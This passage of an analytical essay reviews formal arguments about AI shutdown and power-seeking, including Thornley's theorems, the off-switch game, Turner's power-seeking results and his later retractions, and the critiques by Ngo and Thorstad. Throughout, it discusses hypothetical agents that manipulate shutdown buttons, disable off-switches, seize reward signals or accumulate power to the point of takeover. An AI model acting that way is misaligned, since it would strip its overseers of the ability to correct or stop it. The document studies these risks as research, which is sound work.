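| Pareto Indifference | It likes two histories equally if they match in goal achievement at every step and in the time of shutdown | Third |
| Patience | It will accept less now for enough more later | Third |

The First Theorem holds that an agent meeting its six conditions reliably chooses Prevent if it prefers the unpressed prospect, and Cause if it prefers the pressed one. The three options lead to the same two prospects, apart from the record of which option the agent chose. The agent doesn't care about that record, so the only difference that matters to it is how likely each option makes each prospect. If it prefers the unpressed prospect, Better Chances implies that it prefers Prevent, the option that makes that prospect most likely.

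This is a conditional result. If the agent has no preference about the button, the theorem gives no reason to expect manipulation.

### The theorems that need complete preferences

The Second Theorem is about how often an agent could lack such a preference, and here Thornley assumes Completeness. A person might have no preference between becoming a lawyer and becoming a musician, and still have none after learning that the lawyer's job pays slightly more. Thornley calls this a *preferential gap*. It differs from indifference, because an indifferent person would now choose law. Completeness rules out preferential gaps, so an agent that lacks a preference between two options must be indifferent between them. By Transitivity, the agent would then prefer either option to the other if that option were improved.

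Thornley's example is an agent that discovers facts. Its life is short or long, depending on when someone presses the button, and in either case it discovers between zero and five facts. Among lives of the same length, it prefers more facts to fewer, since otherwise it would be bad at its job. There are 36 ways to pair a short life with a long one. Because the long lives all differ in value, the agent can be indifferent between a given short life and at most one of them. So it lacks a preference in at most 6 pairs, and in the other 30 or more it cares when the button is pressed.

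Without Completeness, this doesn't follow. An agent could prefer more facts to fewer within each length of life and have a preferential gap in all 36 pairs without violating Transitivity. Thornley later based a proposed solution on this pattern of preferences.

The Third Theorem answers an objection to the first. Manipulating a shutdown button usually takes time and energy, so an agent with other things to do might not try. Thornley replies that an agent must be patient to be useful, and that a patient agent will make sacrifices to influence whether it is shut down. Suppose the fact-finder would rather discover 101 facts in the second hour than 50 in the first. Suppose also that it doesn't care whether it shuts down now or after an hour in which it finds nothing. It is then indifferent between finding 50 facts before shutting down and finding 50 facts, idling for an hour and shutting down.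 But it prefers finding nothing in the first hour and 101 facts in the second to the option with the idle hour. By Transitivity, it will give up 50 facts to still be running in the second hour.

In the general proof, Completeness ensures that the agent either prefers carrying on to shutting down at a given moment, prefers shutting down, or is indifferent. If it prefers carrying on, Thornley derives that it is willing to sacrifice something earlier to carry on. If it prefers shutting down, he derives that it is willing to sacrifice something to shut down. If it is indifferent, he derives both results. The more patient the agent is, the more it will sacrifice.

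This theorem doesn't by itself predict behaviour. It ranks whole histories, such as "no facts, then 101, then shutdown" and "50 facts, then shutdown", but it doesn't establish that the agent will ever have an action that exchanges one for the other. The agent has such an action only if the effort that would have produced the 50 facts is enough to stop someone pressing the button, which depends on the button and the people around it.

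Thornley says his theorems cover a wider class of agents than the 2015 results, and he is right in the respect that matters here. An expected-utility agent automatically has complete preferences, because it gives every option a number and any two numbers can be compared. The First Theorem also covers agents with preferential gaps, which no single utility function can describe. The Second places no condition on how the agent handles probabilities, so it also applies to an agent that gives extra weight to the worst case. The Third does use numbers called utilities, but these only measure how far the agent achieves its goals at each step. The objection that a result "assumes expected utility" therefore applies to the results of Soares and colleagues but not to Thornley's.

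A critic of Thornley's theorems has to name a condition to dispute. Thorstad does this in objections about what a useful agent must be like. Some expected-utility agents also fall outside the First Theorem. For example, an agent that assigns a large negative utility to touching the button violates Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation, and it may leave the button alone.

### An expected-utility agent that accepts shutdown

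Expected-utility maximization is not enough to make an agent resist shutdown. "The Off-Switch Game," by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, describes an expected-utility maximizer that has a positive reason to keep its off-switch working.

A robot is considering an action. It can bypass the human and act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off. The robot's utility is the outcome's value to the human, which the robot doesn't know.

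Suppose the action is equally likely to be worth +10 or −8 to the human. Going ahead has expected utility $0.5 \times 10 - 0.5 \times 8 = 1$, and switching off has utility 0. If the robot waits and the human knows which case it is, the human allows the action when it is worth +10 and switches the robot off when it is worth −8, so waiting has expected utility $0.5 \times 10 + 0.5 \times 0 = 5$. The robot therefore waits, and it would give up as much as 4 units of utility to let the human decide.

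The robot has a reason to wait only if the human's decision carries information. If a coin toss decided whether the robot was switched off, waiting would be worth only 0.5, and the robot would go ahead without waiting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make the same point about a switch struck by lightning.

Their theorem assumes that the human always decides correctly, but the example still works if the human sometimes errs. With a probability of error $q$ in either direction, waiting is worth $5 - 9q$, which is better than the 1 from going ahead as long as the human errs less than about 44 per cent of the time. This threshold drops quickly as the robot becomes more confident. If it is 90 per cent sure that the action is worth +10, going ahead is worth 8.2 and waiting is worth $9 - 9.8q$, so it waits only if the error rate is below about 8 per cent. A robot that is completely sure won't wait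 if there is any chance of human error. Sometimes people would want a robot not to wait. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off-switch.

This robot follows the same decision rule as the agents in the 2015 paper, but its utility function and information are different. In the 2015 model, a button press gives the agent no evidence about whether $U_N$ is the right goal, because the agent's goal is simply $U$. In the off-switch game, a press is evidence that the robot's action was bad by its own standard. Expected utility alone therefore doesn't determine whether an agent resists shutdown.

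Soares and colleagues had already considered uncertainty about the goal and found it inadequate. They imagined an agent that maximizes people's internal satisfaction without knowing what produces it. It would study whether opiates or stimulants work better and resist attempts to stop it drugging people. The off-switch theorem doesn't apply to this agent, because its uncertainty isn't about what the humans actually want. The theorem assumes that the robot has correctly been given the goal of satisfying human preferences, and a large part of the button's purpose was to make that unnecessary. MIRI's later doubts are similar. According to Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference*, MIRI thinks that nobody knows how to build a superintelligent AI on this plan, or how to do it correctly even if it could be built.

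Another kind of expected-utility agent has its reason to obey built into its utilities. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) proves that no single reward function of the usual kind can meet all five of the 2015 requirements across a certain class of environments where the agent can tamper with its own rewards. He then gives an agent a weighted sum of five utilities, with the most weight on waiting for the human and the least on the task. In a one-step version of the off-switch game, this agent's best policy is always to wait, and it meets every requirement except the one about successors, which can't arise in a single step.

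A weighted sum is still one number, so this agent maximizes expected utility too. In Thornley's terms, it cares about manipulating the button for its own sake. Thornley doubts that engineers could rely on training to produce such an aversion. A trained agent might learn to avoid only the kinds of manipulation it met in training, or its aversion might be too weak to stop it from taking a big enough opportunity. Nayebi's weights make the aversion strong enough if training can install them. They don't ensure that it covers new kinds of manipulation, which Nayebi regards as an ordinary machine-learning problem of getting the right data.

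### Why the reassuring result also depends on expected utility

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth 2025) examines the off-switch theorem as closely as others have examined the theorems about danger. Neth grants, for the sake of argument, that it makes sense to describe an AI system with a decision rule, but notes that nothing in the architecture of current systems obviously corresponds to one. The theorem still needs three strong assumptions, namely that the robot maximizes expected utility, is certain that it will update its beliefs correctly, and can read the human's preferences without error.

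Neth uses an example from Russell in which an assistant called Rob is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking is worth between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking at once has expected utility 40. If Rob asks first, Alice approves with probability 0.9, in which case the booking is worth 45 on average, so asking has expected utility 40.5. Rob therefore asks, but the advantage over booking at once is only 0.5.

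Now suppose the line is bad, and Rob sometimes hears "yes" as "no" or the reverse. If this happens with probability $q$, asking is worth $40.5 - 41q$. When the error rate is above about 1.2 per cent, Rob books the hotel without asking. He is still maximizing Alice's expected utility, and he is right to think that the booking will probably please her.

The other two assumptions matter because the off-switch theorem resembles a result by the statistician I. J. Good, that free information never makes an expected-utility agent worse off in expectation. Neth points out that this can fail for agents with other decision rules. An agent that cares especially about the worst case may turn down free information because the evidence might be misleading, and an agent that won't assign precise probabilities may turn it down too. Even an expected-utility agent may sometimes do so if it thinks it might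 update its beliefs wrongly. Neth argues that any physical machine should think this, because correct updating is computationally intractable in general and hardware can go wrong.

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber et al., 2025) shows that when the human and the AI each know things the other doesn't, giving them a limited channel to communicate can make the AI defer less under optimal play.

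Neth's objection affects how much we can conclude from the fact that trained systems don't maximize expected utility. People usually raise this fact against arguments that AI is dangerous, and it does mean that the 2015 theorems don't apply directly. But the off-switch theorem, which is an argument that a certain kind of AI would be safe, doesn't apply directly either. Without the assumption of expected utility maximization, we have less reason to expect either resistance from one kind of agent or deference from the other.

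### What the authors have said since

The abstract of Thornley's April 2024 preprint states that the theorems "show" that agents that meet a few harmless-looking conditions often act to cause or prevent the pressing of the button. In the version that *Philosophical Studies* published online that June, and in print in 2025, the theorems "suggest" it. The new wording is more accurate, because none of the theorems contains the word "often". They establish what an agent does if it has a preference about the button, and how few pairs of outcomes can leave it without one. They don't establish how often a useful agent would be in a position to act on such a preference, which is a judgement about the world.

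Soares and Yudkowsky returned to the 2015 model in *Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility*, part of the online material for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They address the assumption in a footnote, saying they don't expect real AI systems to have utility functions that programmers can set as they like. They compare the model to a textbook exercise in which a perfect sphere rolls down a perfectly smooth slope, and argue that someone who can't solve that exercise will have even more trouble with a real ball on a real hill. They also report that MIRI ran workshops on the problem with mathematicians, including an International Mathematical Olympiad gold medallist, and that nobody came up with a really good idea.

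Some complications of the real world make the problem easier, contrary to what Soares and Yudkowsky argue, so the comparison supports less than they take from it. In the example with payoffs of 10 and $c$, manipulation reduced the agent's payoff, and a range of values for $c$ kept the agent honest. If manipulation doesn't reduce the payoff, which is the equivalent of removing friction, only a value of exactly 10 keeps the agent honest. Soares and Yudkowsky could reply that a more capable agent would find ways to manipulate people that reduce its payoff less, so the frictionless case is the one to prepare for. That may be right, but the model provides no evidence for this claim about capable agents.

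They also regret the name and would now prefer something like the "preference-learning problem", because they wanted an AI that lets people keep correcting its preferences, and the button was only a vivid example. This makes the problem more dependent on the idealization, because an AI whose preferences people can correct must have preferences of a kind that can be corrected, whereas people can check whether a machine leaves its button alone without knowing anything about its preferences.

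Readers argued about the assumption when *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, a September 2025 LessWrong post, reproduced this material. One commenter called the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, the standard conditions under which an agent counts as maximizing expected utility, "a dead-end". The commenter said that the axioms don't describe humans, companies or language models, and that building them into a toy problem makes it hard to reason about or even unsolvable. Another replied that they are the best theorems available, and that rejecting their implications is like rejecting a prediction of Newton's theory of gravity because the theory has holes. A third answered that physicists know when Newton's theory stops being accurate, whereas animals and language models depart from utility maximization all the time and nobody has a rule for when it is safe to ignore this.

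## The view that the idealization misdirected the question

After the first power-seeking theorems had appeared, the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo argued to Turner in a LessWrong comment thread that theorems about optimal policies describe something other than the systems people want to predict. He thought this was a worse defect than being slightly wrong about the right subject, as Newton's theory of gravity is about planets. Turner disagreed at length, but later decided that Ngo had been right.

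### A cheat sheet and a skill

Turner first claimed that most reward functions lead to agents with strong instrumental goals. Ngo replied that this depends on how the agent develops. A highly intelligent planner that has no goals yet would probably acquire such goals if trained on a random reward function, but a randomly initialized neural network would probably get stuck in some mediocre behaviour and never form the concept of a goal. People also choose the rewards during training, so they might produce intelligent systems that never learned large-scale ambitions.

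Turner accepted that the path matters. Ngo then called it misguided to think about optimal policies at all. The optimal policy for a human, judged by reproductive success, would be the best possible arrangement of neurons. Someone with that arrangement would probably be born knowing an enormous amount, but this doesn't help us predict or change what actual people do.

Turner answered that researchers often use training algorithms that provably converge to an optimal policy, so they should know what happens at the optimum. He said that anyone who thinks a design is dangerous at the optimum but safe before reaching it should have a good explanation. He added that optimal behaviour is easier to analyze than nearly optimal behaviour. Ngo's objection sounded to him like hearing how a spherical cow rolls downhill and replying that real cows aren't spheres. Turner called the optimal case a relaxed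 problem, in which one leaves out some difficulties, solves what remains and then puts the difficulties back.

The convergence proofs mostly cover tabular algorithms, which keep a separate entry for every possible situation. Turner conceded that nobody uses these for serious tasks, and Ngo added that almost none of the interesting results carry over to neural networks. We also don't need to know the optimum to understand a system that falls short of it. Ngo knew almost nothing about the optimal policy for the video game StarCraft but could still say that AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft player, was not going to take over the world.

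His main objection was that an optimal tabular policy is "a cheat sheet" and has nothing to do with skill. For example, only 5,478 positions can arise in noughts and crosses, so somebody could print the best move for each, and a player reading from the printout would look just like one who understands the game. Chess has more than $10^{40}$ positions, so no such printout can exist, and anyone who plays well has to rely on habits, rules of thumb and limited lookahead. Most of the environments in the power-seeking proofs are small enough that following a cheat sheet would look the same as having skill.

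Ngo compared this with Blockhead, the philosopher Ned Block's imaginary machine that holds a conversation by looking up a stored reply to anything a person could say. Few people would study Blockhead to learn about intelligence. Ngo also responded to the spherical cow analogy. In his version, making the cow spherical also makes it infinitely heavy, so the model seems to show the cow rolling downhill when the hill is actually falling into a black hole.

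A useful simplification gets closer to the real thing as we correct it. The coffee robot suggests that optimal policies often don't. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that someone switches the robot off on the way, and the discount rate is 0.999. The optimal policy disables the switch and earns about 0.998. A robot that never touches the switch earns about 0.989, which is 99 per cent as much, so the two are almost the same by the measure that training uses. We therefore learn very little about whether a robot will disable its off-switch from knowing that its policy is nearly optimal.

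Turner's best reply was that we can often predict what a strong agent *won't* do. He couldn't say how Garry Kasparov would open a chess game, but he was sure that Kasparov wouldn't let him deliver checkmate in two moves. Similarly, if even we can see that most goals go better when the agent stays switched on, a superintelligent agent will see it too. He also suggested replacing the optimal policy with the output of some particular algorithm $A$, which takes an environment $M$ and a reward function $R$ and produces a policy. The average return from state $s$ is then

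$$\int V_R^{A(M,R)}(s,\gamma)\,dF(R)$$

where $V_R^{A(M,R)}$ is the value that the algorithm's policy achieves and $F$ describes how likely each reward function is. This removes the requirement of optimality. It also avoids a silly inference that Turner himself brought up, in which some convoluted series of actions would turn an agent into a god, and so most agents will immediately become gods.

But the prediction about Kasparov depends on knowing that he wants to win, which we can't learn from the rules of chess. Ngo's last objection was similar. He argued that instrumental convergence is about how a system pursues its learned goals after training, and that those goals may be distributed very differently from reward functions. Networks might, for instance, learn rules of conduct easily but long-range planning only with great difficulty. They could then do well on almost any reward function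 without acquiring instrumental goals. Turner called this a good point but a separate one, and remained highly sceptical that the theory made anyone worse at thinking about real agents.

### What reward does during training

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Turner explained why a system's goals can differ from the reward function that trained it. The essay is about policy-gradient methods, a family of training algorithms that developers also use on large language models. Their basic update follows this formula:

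$$\nabla_\theta J(\pi_\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\,R(\tau)\right]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's adjustable numbers and $\pi_\theta$ for the policy they produce. $J$ is the average total reward, $\tau$ is one complete attempt at the task, and $R(\tau)$ is the reward for that attempt. Training goes as follows:

1. The network gives each available action a probability, and the system picks one at random according to those probabilities. It repeats this until the attempt ends.
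2. The reward function scores the attempt.
3. For each action taken, the training procedure works out what small change to the network would make that action more likely in that situation. This is the term $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$.
4. The procedure multiplies the change by the reward and applies it. A reward of 2 pushes twice as hard as a reward of 1, a reward of 0 doesn't push at all, and a negative reward makes the action less likely.

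The reward enters only at the last step, as a multiplier. Training moves towards higher average reward, because $J$ is the average reward. But nothing in the formula requires the network to represent the reward, let alone want it.

We can work this out for a simple coffee robot whose network has a single adjustable number. Going straight for the coffee earns a reward of 1 nine times out of ten, disabling the switch first always earns 1, and delay doesn't matter. Suppose the robot initially disables the switch once in a thousand attempts, and training uses a step size of 0.1. The first time the robot disables the switch, the probability that it will do so again rises from 0.0010 to about 0.0011. At the average rate of change, it needs about 100,000 attempts before it disables the switch half the time. If it starts at one in a billion, it needs about 100 billion. Training tends towards the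 same optimal policy in both cases, but the engineers may stop long before this makes any difference to the robot's behaviour.

Turner gave another example of what convergence would mean. Some tabular algorithms spread the value of a large reward back to every situation from which the agent could eventually reach it. If people learned this way and a drug on the other side of the world were rewarding enough, everyone would end up travelling there to take it. People can avoid this by never trying the drug. The convergence theorems assume thorough exploration, but a real machine that tried every action would soon destroy itself.

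To consider what such a system would come to want, Turner imagined a robot that puts rubbish in a bin, and a person who presses a reward button each time it does. The update strengthens whatever computations led to the action, and those probably concern rubbish and bins. Later the robot may work out that it could press the button itself. Pressing it would strengthen the robot's desire to press buttons and weaken its desire to tidy, so a robot that cares about tidying has a reason not to press it. The fact that training selects for high reward doesn't show that the robot will want reward, because training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the goal is the only red object in the training environment, rewarding the robot for reaching the goal also selects for reaching red objects.

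The formula shows that being trained on rewards doesn't by definition make a system want reward, and that a reward function doesn't automatically describe the system's goals. It doesn't show that no trained system will want reward. Turner argued for this stronger claim by saying that early in training, a system has no thoughts about reward for training to strengthen. In 2025 he acknowledged that this overlooked language models, which have read about reward before anyone starts rewarding them. He now thinks reward-seeking is more likely than he did in 2022, though he still predicts that ordinary training won't produce it spontaneously. He has also softened the essay's conclusion that reward is "not an optimization target at all". It now says only that reward does not automatically describe the trained system's values.

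Philosophers who use reinforcement learning as a model of human agency face a similar puzzle. In a 2026 talk, de Font Reaulx described two opposing demands on whatever serves as reward in people. It should be simple enough to be an innate signal that drives learning, but it should also be something of basic value that a person tries to achieve. The power-seeking theorems require reward to be something the agent tries to achieve, while in the policy-gradient formula it is only a signal that drives learning.

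This weakens the theorems, because their proof doesn't cover a robot that goes to candy out of habit, whatever the rewards are. Training can leave such a habit in place. If the reward is for candy, training strengthens the habit. If we move the reward to chocolate but the robot only ever tries candy, it earns nothing, all its updates are zero, and it keeps choosing candy.

### Systems that search

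Turner limited the 2022 essay to a certain kind of algorithm, but in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024) he made the much broader claim that nobody had ever used reinforcement learning to train a system that intentionally seeks to maximize reward. He was criticizing Bostrom's claim in *Superintelligence* that reinforcement learning typically means creating such a system. Several commenters thought Turner had argued from the wrong kind of system.

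One of them brought up AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. Before each move it searches through continuations, and a neural network estimates how good the resulting positions are. The commenter argued that the network only stores the results of earlier searching. With enough search, the program would reach the ends of games, and the true scores for winning, losing or drawing would override any mistakes in the estimates. Programs of this type give up pieces or territory when they are ahead, because only winning counts and a smaller lead may be safer, which looks a lot like maximizing the score. Turner replied that AlphaZero plays extremely well even with the search turned off, so most of its ability must come from the network, which need not be maximizing the score.

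The two didn't agree, but the example also limits Ngo's argument. If a program searches directly for the highest score, more computing power brings its behaviour closer to the optimal policy, so for that program the optimal policy is an ordinary simplification, like the spherical cow. The cheat sheet is a better comparison for a system whose behaviour consists mostly of trained habits.

Another commenter proposed a correction to Bostrom. A system that plans ahead may be searching for whatever its *learned* estimate of value favours, which can differ from the reward. Such a system might or might not try to seize its reward signal. It could also learn to value things that are hard to write into a reward function, such as following norms, but its motives would be harder to predict. I think this is the most useful version of the point because it accepts Turner's distinction between rewards and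 goals without assuming that trained systems never plan.

### What Turner has taken back

Turner has revised his opinion of the theorems many times, withdrawing different claims at different times. The first revision came within weeks of the original post, which had "provably" in its title. Rohin Shah and Vanessa Kosoy noticed a problem with how Turner had interpreted the last theorem, and Turner, who posts as TurnTrout, acknowledged it on 20 December 2019 in *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*.

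Shah, later a co-author of the paper, explained in a comment that the theorem divides a state's POWER among the possible futures that start there, weighting each future by how often it is optimal. If one set of futures contributes $2K$ times as much POWER as another, it is at least $K$ times as likely to be optimal. But calculating these contributions requires already knowing how often each future is optimal. Turner called the relationship "a bit tautological" and said the theorem "wasn't as suggestive as I thought", though he knew of no mistake in any proof. The post's title later became *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*.

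In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Turner called objective maximization an "unnatural or improper frame" for getting the properties we want from advanced AI. He still relied partly on the theorems to reject the design they describe. He argued that very few objectives would lead a maximizer to choose an outcome that isn't catastrophic, so it would be better not to build maximizers.

His harsher judgements came after the 2022 essay. They include a note at the top of the original post and two essays from early 2024, *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* and *Dreams of AI alignment*, which is about misleading technical vocabulary.

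| Date | What Turner said | What this withdraws |
|---|---|---|
| December 2019 | The last theorem shows less about power-seeking than he had suggested | An interpretation; the proof stands |
| 2021 | Objective maximization is a poor frame for alignment (AXRP) | Nothing in the theorems, which he uses as support |
| 2022 | A reward function doesn't describe a trained system's goals | The step from training reward to goal |
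| 2022 or later, on the sequel with Tadepalli | The first paper strongly makes the mistake of treating reward as the goal, and optimal policies are a misleading frame | The first paper's relevance; he thought the sequel might apply to realistic systems |
| Undated note on the exchange with Ngo | Ngo was right, and ignoring him made the work much less useful | The relevance of policies that are optimal for a reward function |
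| May 2023 | The first post is correct in its narrow claims and "practically irrelevant to alignment" (*Seeking Power*) | Relevance; he explicitly keeps the proof |
| Early 2024 | Much of the case for AI accidents depends on word games (*Dreams of AI alignment*) | Part of the case that there is a problem |
| March 2024 | Both power-seeking papers are "irrelevant counting arguments" (*Many arguments*) | The sequel's relevance as well |
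| Undated | He has added disclaimers about reward to the first paper | The reading of reward as a goal |
| 2025 | One of his 2022 arguments against reward-seeking was wrong | Part of the empirical case; he keeps the distinction between reward and goal |

None of these statements withdraws a proof. Turner has also said that he still likes the first paper, is proud of it, and thinks it was well written within its scope. The disclaimers address wording like that in the abstract of the published version, by Turner and colleagues, which describes a debate about whether agents would be "incentivized" to seek power in pursuit of "the objectives we specify for them". This makes the training reward sound like a goal given to the agent.

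In the note on the exchange with Ngo, Turner says the theorems are still informative about "internal utility functions", meaning the scores a system might use in its own planning. The theorems would then be about the trained system rather than the reward function. If a system plans by scoring possible outcomes and choosing the best, the argument about having more options could apply to those scores. But one would first have to show that the system plans this way, and then say something about which scores it is likely to have.

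Turner does expect some systems to move toward maximizing expected utility. In the discussion of *Dreams of AI alignment* he described an agent that cares about dogs in some situations and diamonds in others. Thoughts of dogs keep distracting it from its work, and it ends up with fewer dogs and fewer diamonds than it could have had. Given time and the ability to change itself, it would want to resolve this conflict, and Turner agreed that many such agents would eventually maximize expected utility. He considered this a mild claim, because the agent would choose a utility function that serves what it already cares about and reject one with foreseeably absurd results. The commenter who had raised the issue answered that the agent might choose badly, or choose a utility function that suited it but was terrible for people.

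### From a misleading theorem to a confused problem

Turner estimates that he lost about 3,000 hours of his life to these mistakes. That is good evidence about how to do research and a strong reason for others not to repeat them, but it doesn't show that the question was ill-posed. People can work for years on a good question with the wrong method. The question is ill-posed only if the false assumption is part of it.

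In some cases a failed assumption does make the problem ill-posed. Alignment researchers have often asked which reward function would be safe for a trained system to maximize. If training doesn't produce systems that maximize the reward function they are trained on, that question rests on a false assumption, as did the question of how fast the Earth moves through the ether. Turner's advice was to stop looking for objectives that are safe to maximize and to ask what training does to a system's thinking. The 2015 shutdown model is close to this case because its problem is which utility function programmers should give an agent. Thornley's theorems are further from it because they are about an agent that already has preferences, however it got them.

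The question "Will trained systems gather power?" doesn't depend on the same assumption, and Turner still treats it as a real one. *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* recommends that developers test for autonomous power-seeking and that regulators prepare specific responses in case anyone observes it, which would make no sense if the question had no answer. When a commenter asked about training a system for a very long time on rewards for outcomes, until it learned to pursue outcomes in general, Turner agreed that this might be dangerous, because a system trained to act as an agent may well become one. But he rejected the claim that scaling up language models, with only light training on human feedback, would plausibly produce a system that schemes against people.

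Turner has since made a new argument for expecting power-seeking that doesn't involve optimal policies. People will set up AI systems to finish tasks reliably, and many tasks involve acquiring some kind of power. Training will therefore reward power-seeking repeatedly, and may strengthen a tendency to seek power for its own sake. One commenter replied that this tendency is hard to tell apart from ordinary instrumental behaviour, because any sensible agent would buy some spare computing power just in case, whether or not it also valued power for its own sake. Both were arguing about trained systems, and both thought there was still a question to argue about after the idealization failed.

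Even the 2022 essay, which did most to undermine the theorems, relies on instrumental convergence and gives its own reason to worry about power-seeking. The tidying robot leaves its reward button alone because pressing it would change what the robot cares about, and Turner says the same reasoning holds for most goals a system might have. This is Omohundro's claim that agents protect their goals. A footnote quotes Quintin Pope, one of Turner's collaborators, who pointed out that the robot might still want *control* of the button, to keep anyone from using it to change its values.

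*Dreams of AI alignment* makes a wider accusation. Turner argues that words such as "reward", "agent" and "optimal" bring in conclusions without justifying them, and that much of the case for AI accidents depends on these words. One commenter suggested testing this on a well-known argument by the researcher Ajeya Cotra about how training could lead to an AI takeover, by replacing "reward" with "thing that resulted in reinforcement" and seeing whether the argument still works. The commenter thought it did, but Turner thought that without the word it becomes harder to justify singling out particular long-term goals.

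The coffee robot shows that both can be right, depending on the argument. Suppose someone argues that the robot wants reward, gets more reward if it stays on, and so will resist being switched off. If we replace "reward" with "the number that scales its updates", the first premise becomes the claim that the robot wants that number to be high, which nobody has given a reason to believe. Now suppose someone argues that the robot has learned from many errands to get past obstacles, and will treat a person at the switch as another one. Reward plays no part in this argument. Its premise about how far the robot's training generalizes is also doubtful, but we can test it by putting the robot in that situation.

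Another commenter wanted Turner to criticize arguments rather than vocabulary. People who say "expectation" usually mean a weighted average, the commenter argued, and shouldn't have to keep proving that they don't mean a feeling of anticipation. If a loaded word has led to a bad inference, a critic can spell out what the word means and point to the bad step. Turner answered that he had reached his view this way. He had noticed misleading words, talked to the people who used them, and found mistakes in their reasoning that matched the words. That supports his claim that the vocabulary is harmful, but not the larger claim about the case for AI accidents, because that case depends on the best versions of the arguments, not on how often people make bad ones.

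A commenter on *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, who had been around the field since about 2016, gave a more detailed account of how the mistake happened. The commenter recalled that people already knew how policy gradients work, but confused "optimized for" with "optimal for". Training *optimizes* the coffee robot *for* deliveries, meaning only that it has changed the robot in ways that led to more deliveries. The robot may still be very far from *optimal for* deliveries, and it may or may not be trying to make any.

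People also had reasons for studying the optimum. Researchers at MIRI argued that if we can't even reason clearly about ideal agents, we should fix that first. Others expected future AI to be closer to optimal than the systems of the time, and the most impressive of those systems, such as AlphaGo, did contain a part that searched for high-scoring moves. The same commenter also warned against the opposite mistake. Someone who knows that policy gradients "just" make rewarded actions more likely may wrongly conclude that they can never produce an intelligent planner.

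Turner's challenge is hardest to answer when it is aimed at deconfusion. People often say that they worry about "goal-directed optimizers" but don't know exactly what these are, and so want to clarify the concept. Turner found this odd. A sympathetic commenter compared it to pointing at a blank spot on a map, announcing that a dragon lives there, and then admitting that one has never seen a dragon and isn't sure what the word means. Mathematicians eventually found concepts that made sense of infinity, but that doesn't guarantee that every vague worry has a precise concept behind it. "Goal-directed optimizer" might be a handy term like "chair", with nothing deeper to discover.

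Others replied that AI agents already pursue goals in the everyday sense, since they carry out instructions, and that we don't need a theory of chairs to sit on one. Turner accepts that people will have AI systems that act on their own to achieve tasks, but he doubts these systems will have the internal structure that classic alignment theory describes, in which a system chooses everything it does by its consequences for some overall goal. If he is right, arguments that rely on this structure fail. The question of how much power an autonomous system gathers while carrying out its tasks would still have an answer, but the answer would depend on the structure the system does have.

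## The view that only the formal support is lost

Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, thinks the power-seeking theorems give very little support to the fears people attach to them, but he doesn't think the fears are confused. He writes out the claims that would have to be true, shows how far the theorems go towards establishing them, and lists what someone would still have to argue. He also grants the theorems more than Ngo or the later Turner would. Most of his criticism would stand even if future AI systems were perfect maximizers.

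### From useful to catastrophic

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, starts from an argument by Joe Carlsmith, who writes about AI risk. Carlsmith argued that by 2070 people will be able to build powerful AI agents and will have strong incentives to do so. Agents with bad goals will be much easier to build than agents with good ones, and will still look attractive to use. Some of them will seek power over people, and this will grow until humanity as a whole has lost its power, which would be an existential catastrophe. Instrumental convergence is supposed to support the steps about bad goals and power-seeking. Thorstad separates three claims that people make under that name:

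1. Goal Realization: some things, such as power, would help an agent achieve a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations.
2. Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
3. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: they would be likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose its power, with catastrophic results.

Most people pursue money to some extent, but hardly anyone wants to rule the world, partly because the prospect doesn't appeal to them. So an argument that AI agents will want some power falls far short of showing that they will want all of it.

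According to Thorstad, the 2021 theorem establishes Goal Pursuit, but only for keeping options open and avoiding shutdown. That result depends on assuming that agents are optimal, and an optimal agent pursues whatever is most useful to it. Thorstad mentions that real systems may not be optimal, but he doesn't develop the point. He focuses on the fact that agents have several goals, which can conflict, and gives the example of his own refusal to rob a bank. This objection works better against Bostrom's informal argument than against the theorem, because a reward function can already assign a low reward to every state in which somebody has been robbed.

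The theorem doesn't establish the claim about catastrophe. A coffee robot that disables its off-switch has avoided shutdown, but it may then just deliver the coffee. Avoiding shutdown matters later in Carlsmith's argument, as a reply to the objection that we could switch off a dangerous system, but it doesn't show that the system would become dangerous. Thorstad calls this *premise shifting*, meaning that the theorem supports a different premise from the one in dispute. Turner and colleagues did conjecture that optimal policies would accumulate resources at other agents' expense, but they didn't prove it. Thorstad also cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argues that disempowering people might even reduce an agent's options, since it would leave fewer agents to interact with.

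The claim about catastrophe may be stronger than Carlsmith needs, however. Thorstad's version is about what a wide range of agents would be likely to do, while Carlsmith's premise is that *some* badly aligned systems will seek power. A danger can be serious even if most agents are harmless. If each of 100 independent systems had a 1 per cent chance of pursuing power to the point of catastrophe, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 63 per cent, although real systems share data and training methods, so their chances aren't independent.

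### Clever agents with simple rewards

Thorstad's *wise fool* problem is that these arguments treat an AI agent as clever enough to overpower humanity but too simple to consider the reasons against doing so. In the theorems, each state has a number, and being off is just one of those states. Psychologists use similar models to explain much of animal behaviour but generally consider them a badly incomplete account of human thought. Thorstad adds that a simple reward during training doesn't imply a simple system, because a network may need complex internal processes to do well even at a simple task.

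This objection to the theorems is weaker than it looks. A reward function in the proof only records how good each state is for the agent, however much thought went into those values. If a machine has read all of moral philosophy and concluded that it should let people switch it off, we can describe it with a reward function that gives "off" a high value, provided its preferences are consistent enough. Sophistication does change which reward functions we should expect, and that matters because the theorem gives every shuffle equal weight.

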